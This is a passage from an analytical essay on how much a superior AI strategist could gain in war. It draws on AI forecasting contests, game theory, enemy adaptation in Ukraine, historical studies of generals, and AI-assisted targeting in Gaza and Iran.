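By July 2026, AI systems had closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of the leading system, built by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', as was that of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system gathers current information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models.

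Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also raises the possibility that the machines merely copy the market prices they see. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that by August no entrant on ForecastBench, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market price it was given.

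Contests against current human forecasters avoid the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the programs trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual program.

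Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup open to anyone, and an AI has now won it for the first time, as Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such cups more like exhibition matches than strict tests. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he abandons the view he held a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

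So AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them, and the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* still stands. Its explanation, that people and machines have both reached the limit set by chance, remains unproven, because scores would also be level for a time if machines were overtaking people. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on American interest-rate decisions, which suggests that there is room for improvement on some questions. The next few seasons should provide better evidence.

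Even a clear win for AI would be only weak evidence that it could predict the course of a war. The professionals' contest covers subjects from geopolitics to sport. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, one typical question in the spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. ForecastBench draws some questions from a database of armed conflict, but it mixes them with others about share prices and economic statistics. Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's contests use short-term questions, and answering those well is poor evidence of foresight over a war lasting years.

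A strategist also needs conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if the army attacks the port and what will happen if it waits. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, believes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges. They are hard to score because the army either attacks or waits, and nobody sees the result of the other choice.

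Testing a model on past wars would not solve the problem, because its training data may include their outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably keep that knowledge out of its reasoning.

Machines already have an advantage in speed. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Even if its forecasts were no more accurate than a good staff's, it could produce them for hundreds of alternatives before a decision was due.

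### Planning with a short horizon

If chaos made planning useless for a machine, it would make planning useless for people too. Human generals face the same unpredictable world with worse memories and slower calculation, yet some plan much better than others. A sceptic who claims that a superior planner would gain little therefore has to argue that people have already found nearly all the usable patterns in war.

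That claim is much harder to defend. Human knowledge is still growing, and weather simulations have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, even though the atmosphere is no less chaotic. Heninger and Johnson argue only that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance, and they accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. The scores of the best forecasters are some evidence that the ceiling is low for short-term political questions, but no comparable record exists for the conduct of military campaigns.

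One can also control an unstable system without predicting it far ahead. A person can balance a broom upright on one hand without knowing where it will lean in ten seconds, as long as they correct each lean before the broom tips too far. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

The horizon formula shows why this works. In the earlier military example, errors started at 1 km and doubled every day, so forecasts failed after 6.6 days. If the staff receives equally accurate reports every two days and adjusts the plan each time, its error never grows beyond 4 km. It can continue this way for months, although it can never forecast more than a week ahead. The staff needs a forecast horizon longer than the time it takes to learn what has happened and respond, and a machine that replans in seconds would shorten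 at least part of that time.

Skilled pinball players also avoid chaos where they can. According to AI Impacts, professionals catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the board where its path is unpredictable. A general can do something similar by keeping a large reserve, or by fighting only where the army is strong enough to absorb accidents. In Vinyard's model, the battle is far more predictable when the Blue commander has 900 soldiers than when Blue has 450. But intelligence alone cannot give a commander more soldiers, and a weak army may have to accept a battle that could go either way.

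War is harder to control than a balanced broom because an enemy will try to upset each correction and may deliberately make its own moves hard to predict. Control also depends on being able to change course, but reserves take time to arrive and some decisions are hard or impossible to reverse. A fleet that has landed an army on a hostile coast cannot easily take it off again, and a government that has started a war cannot undo the decision when the next reports come in. Those choices depend on forecasts over months or years, and Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help least with such long-range planning.

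## What remains of an advantage when the enemy adapts?

Rain hinders both armies, but when an enemy adapts by changing its methods in response to one's own, the side with the better plan loses the most.

Edward Luttwak's *Strategy* builds a theory of war on this point. An advancing force can take a broad, direct, paved road or a narrow, winding, unpaved one. The good road would be the obvious choice in peacetime, but in war the bad one may be better because the enemy expects an attack along the good road and defends it. However, the longer route tires soldiers, wears out vehicles and leaves stragglers behind, and the secrecy needed for surprise can ruin preparations. Before the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, strict security prevented the army, air force and marine units from rehearsing together.

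Military methods lose value over time because victory provokes reactions. In a talk, Luttwak (2002) contrasted war with business, where a firm with a good product can simply sell more of it. He argued that a general who keeps repeating a winning formula will eventually fail. If someone invented an unstoppable antitank weapon, for example, enemies would give up tanks. Neutral states may also turn against a winner whose power begins to frighten them.

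Luttwak calls this logic paradoxical. Antulio Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, replies that it consists of ordinary trade-offs between risk and reward. He also points out that success can attract allies, as when Romania abandoned Germany late in the Second World War. Simple arithmetic supports Echevarria on the choice of roads.

### A game of two routes

Suppose an attacker must take route A or route B, and the defender can guard only one. A is the better road. The attacker's chances of success are as follows.

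| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes A | 30% | 90% |
| Attacker takes B | 70% | 10% |

A defender who always guards A will lose 70% of the time to an attacker who takes B. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities so that the attacker cannot predict the choice. If p is the probability that the defender guards A, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.6p on route A and 0.1 + 0.6p on route B. When p is two-thirds, both probabilities are 50%.

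A defender can achieve this by rolling a die each morning, guarding A on a one to four and B on a five or six. No attacker, however clever, can then do better than 50%, because the odds are the same on both routes. The attacker can also guarantee 50% by tossing a coin to choose the route. Game theorists call this the value of the game, the average result that each side can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.

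Reasoning helps the attacker only if the defender makes a mistake. If the defender guards A only half the time, an attacker who works this out will always choose A and succeed 60% of the time. The defender can also choose the right proportions but follow a predictable order. If the guard spends two days on A and one on B in a fixed rotation, an attacker who notices will succeed 70% of the time on the first two days and 90% on the third, or about 77% on average.

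A spy who reports the defender's choice in advance also raises the attacker's chance to about 77%, but does so even against a defender who rolls the die and makes no mistakes. A spy who is wrong one time in five still raises it to 66%. Secret information is just as valuable to the defender, who can use it to cut a coin-tossing attacker's chance from 50% to 20%. Before the battle of Kursk in July 1943, Soviet intelligence uncovered the German plan, and Stalin weakened the rest of a thousand-mile front to defend the threatened sector, where the German tanks drove into layers of minefields and antitank guns.

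An AI strategist would thus gain nothing from cleverness alone against an enemy who played the game perfectly. It would gain from secret information, but so would a human general with the same satellites and spies. In practice, cleverness and information are harder to separate, because a superior mind might infer the enemy's choice from fuel deliveries or radio traffic.

### What the game leaves out

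Real defenders probably seldom play the best mix. They would need to know all four percentages in the table, which nobody knows in a war. Generals would also be reluctant to admit, after losing a battle, that they had chosen the position at random.

Commanders also listen to reports, which an enemy can falsify. In 1944 the shortest crossing from England to France led to the Pas de Calais, so it corresponded to the good road in the game. The Allies used captured German spies to report that the main landing would come there, and Luttwak notes that the Germans still expected it there after the Allies had landed in Normandy. In the game, lies cannot hurt a defender who trusts only the die, but a real commander cannot ignore all reports, because some of them are true.

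A cleverer side may also find a third route. Suppose the attacker discovers route C, which works 80% of the time if unguarded and 20% if guarded. Until the defender learns of it, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. Once the defender learns of it, the best reply is to guard A half the time, C a third of the time and B a sixth of the time, which reduces the attacker's chance to 60%. That is still better than the original 50%, because one guard now has to cover three routes, but the defender's adaptation has removed two-thirds of the gain from the discovery.

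This is a better argument for the value of a superior strategist than anything in the two-route game. How strong it is depends on how many new routes remain to be found and how long the enemy takes to guard each one.

### How fast new weapons lost their edge in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how fast an enemy can adapt. Russia learned to jam Excalibur, an American guided shell. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post in 2024, more than half the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than 10% did, and Ukraine stopped using them. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, gave Congress figures from Jack Watling, a British specialist in land warfare, that show a faster fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The exact rate is uncertain because, according to the Ukrainian assessment, crews fired far fewer shells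 in the later months and nobody observed where many of them landed.

Russia adapted twice in six months to American guided bombs known as JDAMs. The bombs surprised the Russians in February 2023, but within weeks some were missing by up to three-quarters of a mile. An improved version arrived in May. Russia then increased its jamming, and accuracy fell to its lowest point in July. Even so, over 60% of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year, so the countermeasures reduced the weapon's value without eliminating it.

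One smaller bomb, the GBU-39, resisted jamming well, and nearly 90% of those dropped hit their targets. But Ukraine had received its first ones only in November 2023, and Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that worked at the time to lose their effectiveness within a year.

By 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both attacking with small radio-controlled drones, steered by the view from an onboard camera, and spending heavily on jammers to break the radio link. That August, Russian forces in the Kursk region began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which leaves no radio link to jam. In the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), soldiers said these drones played a crucial part in making Ukraine's foothold in Kursk untenable by the end of the winter.

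In March 2025 a Ukrainian drone commander estimated that only about one in ten of his country's drone units used fibre-optic drones effectively. By the middle of the year Ukraine was catching up, and the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, reports that the authorities approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs within months. In September 2026 fibre-optic models made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

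Russia's lead in these drones lasted most of a year, and Ukraine ended it mainly by copying the drones. Stopping them was harder. The main defences in 2025 were gunfire and long tunnels of netting over the roads, and some drones flew in under the nets.

Long-range drones followed a similar course in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine greatly increased its use of interceptor drones in the spring, which by May had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russian attacks then declined noticeably. Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine shot down fell. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports that by late October some Ukrainian air defence units were stopping around 80% of the jet-powered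 drones. These units had needed about four months to find an effective defence, and others may have needed longer.

Patt estimates that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. A radio lasts about three months before its users must reprogram or replace it. These figures cover equipment, and no one has comparable ones for strategies. An enemy may take much longer to recognise and counter a new campaign plan than a new kind of shell.

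### An armoured brigade meets Ukrainian drones

Troops can change their tactics much faster than their equipment. An American armoured brigade of about 3,500 troops had to change its tactics in April 2026 during Combined Resolve, an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. It faced the training centre's resident opposing force and an elite Ukrainian drone unit called Nemesis. The brigade's heavy vehicles threw up plumes of dust that made them easy to spot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment 'decimates' 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

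Nobody fired live ammunition. An observer usually recorded a kill when a drone had hovered over a vehicle long enough. According to TechRadar's *US get harsh wake up call*, the Ukrainians scored so quickly that vehicles counted as destroyed had to go back into the exercise as new ones. Over the two weeks, the Americans got better at camouflage, spreading out and jamming the drones.

In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*, Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company in the brigade, recounts that Ukrainian drones were already overhead when his company drove through the only gate into the training area. Within hours, his soldiers had changed how they occupied positions, scattering their vehicles and hiding them under heavy trees despite the risk of getting stuck in soft ground.

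Watson's company also took Luttwak's bad road, driving through steep, wooded gullies, sometimes across 40-degree slopes, where the terrain hid it from above. Armoured units at Hohenfels usually keep to small roads and trails, which Watson expected the drones to dominate. The company still lost tanks and other armoured vehicles, but Watson says the skies cleared of drones when his troops began to hunt their crews, whom he regards as the weak point of the system.

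Watson's account is good evidence of how fast soldiers can change their behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much the changes helped. He is defending his own unit against press reports of a "drubbing", and he gives no count of losses before and after the changes. On the sixth day, the brigade went on the attack and the Ukrainians began working alongside it, so its later success was partly theirs. Ten days was also too short to solve the equipment problem. Watson says his company never had the drone defences it would have wanted.

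### Acting faster than the enemy can respond

John Boyd, the air-combat theorist, offered the best-known reply to the argument from adaptation. He described combat as a contest between two sides, each repeating a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes its cycle faster changes the situation before the enemy has dealt with the previous change, so the enemy's responses come too late. Luttwak similarly observes that the great commanders of history each had a new idea and moved faster than anyone else, though "not terribly faster".

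In a simple model, one side introduces a new method every d weeks and the enemy counters each one after c weeks. That side leads for a share c/d of the time, or all of the time if c is at least d. If counters take two weeks, a side with a new method every eight weeks leads a quarter of the time, and one with a new method every four weeks leads half the time. A side with a new method every two weeks always leads, although the enemy eventually defeats every method.

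This helps to correct the earlier example of a war of 101 engagements, in which a planner with a 55% chance of winning each one won the war about 84% of the time. If the planner has that edge in only half of the engagements and the rest are even, the chance of winning the war drops to about 69%, and with the edge in only a quarter, to about 60%. Adaptation greatly reduces the advantage in these cases but does not eliminate it.

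The share c/d also understates what a good strategist can do, because a side can save a new method for when it matters most. A method that worked for two weeks would have outlasted the four-day ground offensive in the 1991 Gulf War. Adaptation is a much weaker limit in a short war than in a long one, because the enemy may be defeated before it can adapt.

The enemy can speed up too. If a machine halves the time between one side's new methods and another machine halves the time the enemy needs to counter them, the first side holds an advantage for the same share of the time as before. The enemy would also probe the machine strategist for habits to exploit, as human players have done with otherwise superhuman game programs.

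### Ideas, factories and training

How much a general AI strategist could shorten d depends on what takes up the time. Suppose a new method takes 12 weeks, two to devise and ten to build the equipment and train the troops, and the enemy counters it after four weeks of use. The side with the new methods then leads a third of the time. A machine that devised methods instantly would reduce d to ten weeks and raise that share to 40%. Halving the time for building and training instead would reduce d to seven weeks and raise the share to 57%.

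An army can introduce methods more often than every 12 weeks by preparing several at once. But this requires more workshops and instructors, which faster thinking does not provide.

In Ukraine, production and training seem to have taken much longer than thinking. The idea behind the fibre-optic drone was decades old, since American antitank missiles of the Cold War also trailed a guidance wire. By September 2024, within weeks of Russia's first use of the drones, Ukrainian forces had brought one down and could study it. Six months later, only about a tenth of Ukraine's drone units could use fibre-optic drones well. Most of the cable came from China, and even good units were still testing models and had no settled routine for flying them.

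Supply remained a problem after Ukraine mastered the technique. Building AI data centres has caused a shortage of fibre-optic cable, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reports that one Ukrainian firm saw prices rise tenfold while Russia secured 37 million miles of cable. Quantity matters because the armies use so many drones. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (2025) put Ukraine's total drone output at roughly two million in 2024, with nearly three million expected in 2025.

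Ideas and foresight still mattered. When jamming became a serious problem, both sides were looking to AI to guide drones through the last part of their flight. A group of Russian volunteers saw that a cable would do the job more cheaply and reliably. Harasym and colleagues also blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the jet-powered drones. A correct forecast in the spring would have let manufacturers start earlier on an interceptor fast enough to catch them, though it would not have made the factories work faster.

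Software is the clearest case where better thinking could directly speed up adaptation, because it needs no factory. Patt reports that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieve about 50% efficiency with their drones, while units that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20%. An AI that could rewrite a drone's software overnight might give every unit the advantage of having its own programmers. Official procedures could still delay the new software, since Patt says the Pentagon's security approval can take months or even years.

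Habits and institutions also slow armies. Echevarria argues that major change is as hard for America's enemies as for the United States, because it goes against established traditions. Before its 2006 war in Lebanon, the Israeli army had shifted its training and purchases from conventional battle towards counterterrorism. Hezbollah then fought it in ways that required conventional skills, and the army shifted back towards them only after the war. Such delays lengthen both c for one side and d for the other.

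A good strategist could therefore look for methods that the enemy will be slow to counter, as well as for ways to produce new methods faster. If c, the time the enemy takes to counter a method, rises from two weeks to eight, a side that produces a new method every eight weeks leads all the time instead of a quarter of it. Ukraine was slow to counter Russia's fibre-optic drones. The jammers on which it had spent heavily were useless against them, and it could not match them until it had obtained the cable and retrained its pilots.

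## How much have better command and better information decided past wars?

A general who wins a war may have planned well, commanded the stronger army or been lucky, and nobody can rerun the war under a different general to find out which. *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, by the Columbia University political scientist Richard Betts, takes this problem seriously and answers ten arguments that effective strategy is impossible.

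One of those arguments is that people tell good strategy from bad only by the result. After France fell in 1940, for example, Winston Churchill's government chose to fight on. The choice now looks wise, but it would look reckless if Britain had lost. The historian David Reynolds has argued that it rested partly on bad reasons, including a belief that the German economy was close to collapse.

Betts calls the chances of carrying out any particular strategy successfully "weak at best", but he does not give up on strategy. He argues that chaos in war is neither constant nor complete, and that anyone who rejects all prediction has no reason to prefer one plan to another. He prefers simple plans, as experienced officers do.

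### Skill and luck in a run of victories

*Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, retells a conversation between the physicist Enrico Fermi and General Leslie Groves during the Manhattan Project. Fermi asked what made a general great. Groves said winning five battles in a row, which about three generals in a hundred managed. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, would do so by luck.

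Great generals may exist despite Fermi's calculation, but five victories are too few to identify them. Suppose 10 generals in 100 are good and win 75% of their battles, while the other 90 are ordinary and win half. If they all fight five battles, about 2.4 of the good generals and 2.8 of the ordinary ones will win all five. A general with a perfect record is therefore slightly more likely to be ordinary than good. After ten straight victories, the odds would be about six to one that the general was good, but few commanders fight ten major battles.

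Simkin and Roychowdhury counted 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats among German fighter pilots of the First World War, a loss rate of about 10.7% per fight. At that rate, a pilot had about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 fights in a row, the number of victories credited to Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron". Among 2,894 pilots, there was a 29% chance that at least one would do so. They estimate that Richthofen was probably only in the top 27% for skill, and conclude that the leading aces owed their scores mostly to luck.

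Their figures allow a larger role for skill than that conclusion suggests. New pilots lost about 25% of their first fights, while Richthofen's estimated loss rate is 2.5%. A pilot who loses 2.5% of the time has a 13% chance of winning 80 fights in a row, and one who loses 25% of the time has practically none. Luck may explain why Richthofen stood out among several hundred very good pilots, but those pilots were all far more able or experienced than beginners.

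### Measuring commanders

Ethan Arsht, an analyst, tried to rate generals with "wins above replacement", a statistic from baseball. His version estimates how many more battles a general won than an ordinary commander would have won with the same forces. According to Big Board Gaming's *Best General?*, Napoleon came first, with 16.7 extra wins in 43 battles, and Julius Caesar came second, with 7.4.

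Napoleon won 38 of the 43 battles, so an ordinary general would have won about 21. That is a large rise, from roughly 50% to 88%. But the data are poor. Arsht took his battles from Wikipedia, and InsideHook's *The Greatest Tactical General in History by the Numbers* points out that the list has only nine of Alexander the Great's battles and leaves out Genghis Khan. The method also credits the general with everything that army size does not explain, including better troops and subordinates.

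Napoleon also lost his last wars. In the summer of 1813 his enemies agreed on the Trachenberg Plan, under which each of their armies would retreat when Napoleon himself approached and attack when it faced one of his marshals. They wore down his forces this way for two months, then combined and beat him at Leipzig. They adapted to a better commander without becoming better commanders themselves. The same plan might fail against an AI strategist, since copies of it could direct every army at once.

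Researchers have measured the effect of junior officers much more carefully. Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), in *Frontline Leadership*, used records of 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War. They rated each captain, who led about 100 men, by how few of his soldiers deserted in quiet weeks. In 19 major battles, desertions on the day of battle and the next two days rose by 2.5% in companies with above-average captains and by 4.3% in the others.

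Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the army had given its best captains the steadiest companies, which would have made the comparison misleading. A captain's rating was unrelated to his company's earlier desertions or to the rating of the man he replaced. They also studied companies whose captain had died in the previous battle, which made the change of leader close to accidental. When the successor was better, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7%.

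Good captains were more likely than others to die in battle, which suggests that they led by example. A machine at headquarters could not do that. *What makes Effective Leaders?* (Dippel and Ferrara, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that captains affected cohesion more than officers of any other rank. However, desertion is only one part of fighting power, and generals work mostly on other parts. The UCLA Anderson Review notes that colonels and generals set tactics and strategy.

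The best evidence on more senior officers comes from dismissals. *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates* (Wagstaff, 2017) describes Wagstaff's research with Dan Reiter on American and German divisions in the Second World War. Divisions that performed badly lost their generals sooner, and they performed better after a general had been dismissed for cause.

The American 90th Division did so badly in Normandy that staff officers wanted to break it up. Its new commander, Raymond McLain, gave General Omar Bradley a list of 16 officers he wanted removed. Bradley later called the division one of the most outstanding in Europe, according to a 2012 article on the website of CNAS, an American research institute.

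Some of that improvement would probably have come anyway. Armies dismiss generals after bad results, which are partly due to bad luck. Bad luck seldom lasts, so a division that kept its general might also have recovered. Replacing generals also did not always help. Wagstaff finds that in Vietnam, senior commanders identified and removed the generals of underperforming divisions, but the removals did little to improve performance in combat.

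### German skill against Allied resources

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel and military historian, tried to measure the skill of whole armies. For each of several dozen battles in 1943 and 1944, he calculated an expected result from the two sides' numbers, weapons, terrain and posture. He attributed the difference between the expected and actual results to combat effectiveness. In *A Genius for War* (1977), he concluded that German soldiers inflicted about 50% more casualties on British and American troops than they suffered. Overall, he judged 100 Germans to be worth about 120 of their Western opponents.

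Dupuy measured skill as whatever his other factors failed to explain, so any error in those factors also affects his measure of skill. The historian John Sloan Brown objected that the sample contained too many elite German divisions and that Dupuy had weighted some factors wrongly. Dupuy's organisation also compiled HERO, a large dataset on battles that political scientists have often used. Wagstaff warns that later reviewers found most of its codings incorrect.

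Tests of a later model from the same school show how much such calculations can miss. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VII)* (Lawrence, 1997) lists eight Second World War battles that the model had trouble with. In one, the American raid on Makin island, the model at first predicted that the defenders would win, but the Marines had won.

Even if Dupuy was right, an enemy could cancel a 20% advantage in skill with 20% more troops of the same kind. Against twice as many troops, the more skilful army has only 60% of its opponent's strength. Germany was fighting the Soviet Union, the British Empire and the United States at once, and in 1944 the United States alone built more than twice as many aircraft as Germany.

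Dupuy measured German skill in fighting battles, but German strategy was terrible. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated, and declared war on the United States six months later. A better strategist might have avoided fighting all three at once. Germany's defeat is often cited to show that skill cannot beat resources, but it is evidence about the limits of superior tactics and only weak evidence about the limits of superior strategy.

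### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

In the Gulf War of 1991, 795,000 coalition troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand and lost only about 240 killed, as the political scientist Stephen Biddle points out in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). That death rate, fewer than one in 3,000, was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967.

About 150 Americans died in battle, fewer than almost anyone had expected. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution had used a mathematical model of combat to estimate between about 1,000 and 4,100 American dead, so even his lowest figure was roughly seven times the actual number. The political scientist John Mearsheimer did better, predicting fewer than 1,000 American deaths and a quick victory. He based his forecast largely on his judgement that the Iraqi army was not good enough to fight a mobile armoured war.

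Biddle argues that the new weapons made the enemy's mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. Many people credited the result to American technology, but he argues that technology alone cannot explain it, because Marines in older tanks and lightly armoured vehicles also lost very few men. Nor can superior skill alone, since skilful armies had suffered much heavier losses when beating clumsy ones in the past.

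The Iraqis made many mistakes. Republican Guard crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop an American shell, and it made the positions visible from far away. They also posted too few lookouts to warn of an attack. In the battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February, American tanks with thermal sights found them in a sandstorm, and one troop destroyed dozens of vehicles in 23 minutes without losing any of its own. In computer simulations of this battle that Biddle drew on, American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided their main mistakes, and also when the simulated Americans lost their main technical advantages.

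Invented figures can illustrate how the two causes multiply each other. Suppose a careless defender leaves 80% of its tanks exposed and a careful one 10%, and old weapons destroy 40% of exposed tanks and new ones 90%. The defender then loses the following share of its tanks in each case.

| | Old weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Careless defender | 32% | 72% |
| Careful defender | 4% | 9% |

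New weapons add 40 percentage points against the careless defender and only five against the careful one. Better planning may work the same way. If so, an AI strategist that excels at finding and exploiting mistakes would gain much more against an enemy who makes many than against a competent one.

The coalition's success also depended on its modest aim of freeing Kuwait, which it could achieve by defeating the Iraqi army in the field. Saddam Hussein remained in power, and twelve years later the United States fought a second war to remove him.

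### The promise to lift the fog of war

Many American officers took the Gulf War as a sign of what better information could do. The most prominent was Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1994 to 1996. In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), he argued that the United States could link its sensors, computers and weapons into a "system of systems" that would let commanders see nearly everything of military importance in an area 200 miles on each side, day or night, in any weather.

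The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a good test, since the American forces had far better networks than in 1991. On 2 April an armoured battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates, southwest of Baghdad. That night several thousand Iraqi troops with dozens of tanks and other armoured vehicles attacked it. Marcone later said he had received almost no warning. His battalion won easily because it was much better trained and equipped, but the network had missed one of the largest Iraqi counterattacks of the war.

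A year earlier, the American military had tested its ideas about information in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and involved about 13,500 people. The American side, Blue, had detailed databases on the enemy and the latest tools for analysing them. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a fictional country in the Persian Gulf.

Van Riper expected Blue to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger and used light signals to launch aircraft. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The attack sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier, and would have killed many thousands of sailors and marines in a real war.

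The organisers put the ships back and carried on. They then restricted what Red could do, for example by making it switch on air defence radars so that Blue could destroy them. Van Riper stopped commanding Red in protest, and the organisers later conceded in their report that they had ended up scripting the outcome.

Van Riper's attack is less conclusive than its fame suggests. The exercise had to continue because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise their part. Defenders of the exercise also say that peacetime rules had kept the ships unrealistically close to shore and that the simulation misrepresented the ships' defences. The attack shows that an enemy can choose methods that leave little for sensors to detect, but it does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

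Van Riper mainly criticized a doctrine called effects-based operations. Its planners modelled the enemy country as a system of connected parts, such as leaders, power stations and public opinion. They looked for actions that would produce a chosen effect, such as the government's surrender, without having to destroy its army.

In August 2008 General James Mattis, who then led the command that had organised Millennium Challenge, ordered it to stop using the doctrine of effects-based operations. In his memorandum, he argued that the doctrine assumed war was more predictable than it is and required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could obtain. He also thought it encouraged headquarters to control too much. He pointed to Israel's poor performance in Lebanon in 2006, to which he believed similar ideas had contributed.

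Mattis kept part of the approach, accepting that planners can trace effects through closed systems such as an electricity grid or a railway network. Some Air Force officers replied that effects-based planning had already worked in the 1991 air campaign, and that Mattis was blaming a sound idea for bad versions of it. His memorandum is an experienced commander's judgement rather than a measurement. A machine that could model societies much better than a 2008 staff might overcome some of his objections, but it would still need information, and Van Riper had won by denying information to his opponent.

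### AI-supported targeting since 2023

Recent wars have produced the first large-scale evidence on AI in targeting. Israel's military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year there and that its new system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day.

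The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In March the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools were helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

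AI seems to have contributed to this pace, but nobody can tell from these totals how much. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that credits AI only in part for the first day's strikes. The number of strikes also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, how much time planners had to prepare and what the military counted as one target.

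There is less evidence that AI has made strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced harm to civilians, which increased after AI was introduced. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, since a military may change its targets or rules in the same period.

On the first day of the war in Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was involved. O'Connor mentions reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it is not yet known how much AI was to blame.

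Political results have not kept pace with the strikes. In Gaza, Hamas still held part of the territory when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war. The first day's attack on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him. Cooper reportedly told Washington in July 2026 that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

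Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Former officials also said the AI systems had largely done what they were built to do.

These wars provide little evidence about whether a general AI strategist would be decisive, because the Gospel and Maven are specialised AI. They helped find and strike targets, while people chose the war aims and judged what bombing could achieve. A superior strategist might have advised against going to war, chosen a more limited aim or found a better way to end it. But the war in Iran shows that a state can find and strike targets far faster and still not get the result it wants.

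### When superior command counted most

Germany's campaigns against France and the Soviet Union suggest that better command can settle a war when the enemy lacks the space or reserves to recover. In May 1940 the Allies had more tanks than Germany, but France had sent its main mobile reserve north into the Low Countries. It had little left to stop the German breakthrough at Sedan and surrendered within six weeks. In 1941 the German army used similar methods and captured some three million Soviet soldiers. But the Soviet Union had the space to retreat and the people to raise new armies, and by December it was counterattacking outside Moscow.

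France in 1940 and Iraq in 1991 each made a serious mistake that their enemy could exploit at once, and neither had the time or reserves to recover. The victors had enough force to finish the campaign before the other side could adapt. Defeating the opposing army was also enough to achieve their immediate aims, because France could then no longer defend Paris and Iraq could no longer hold Kuwait.

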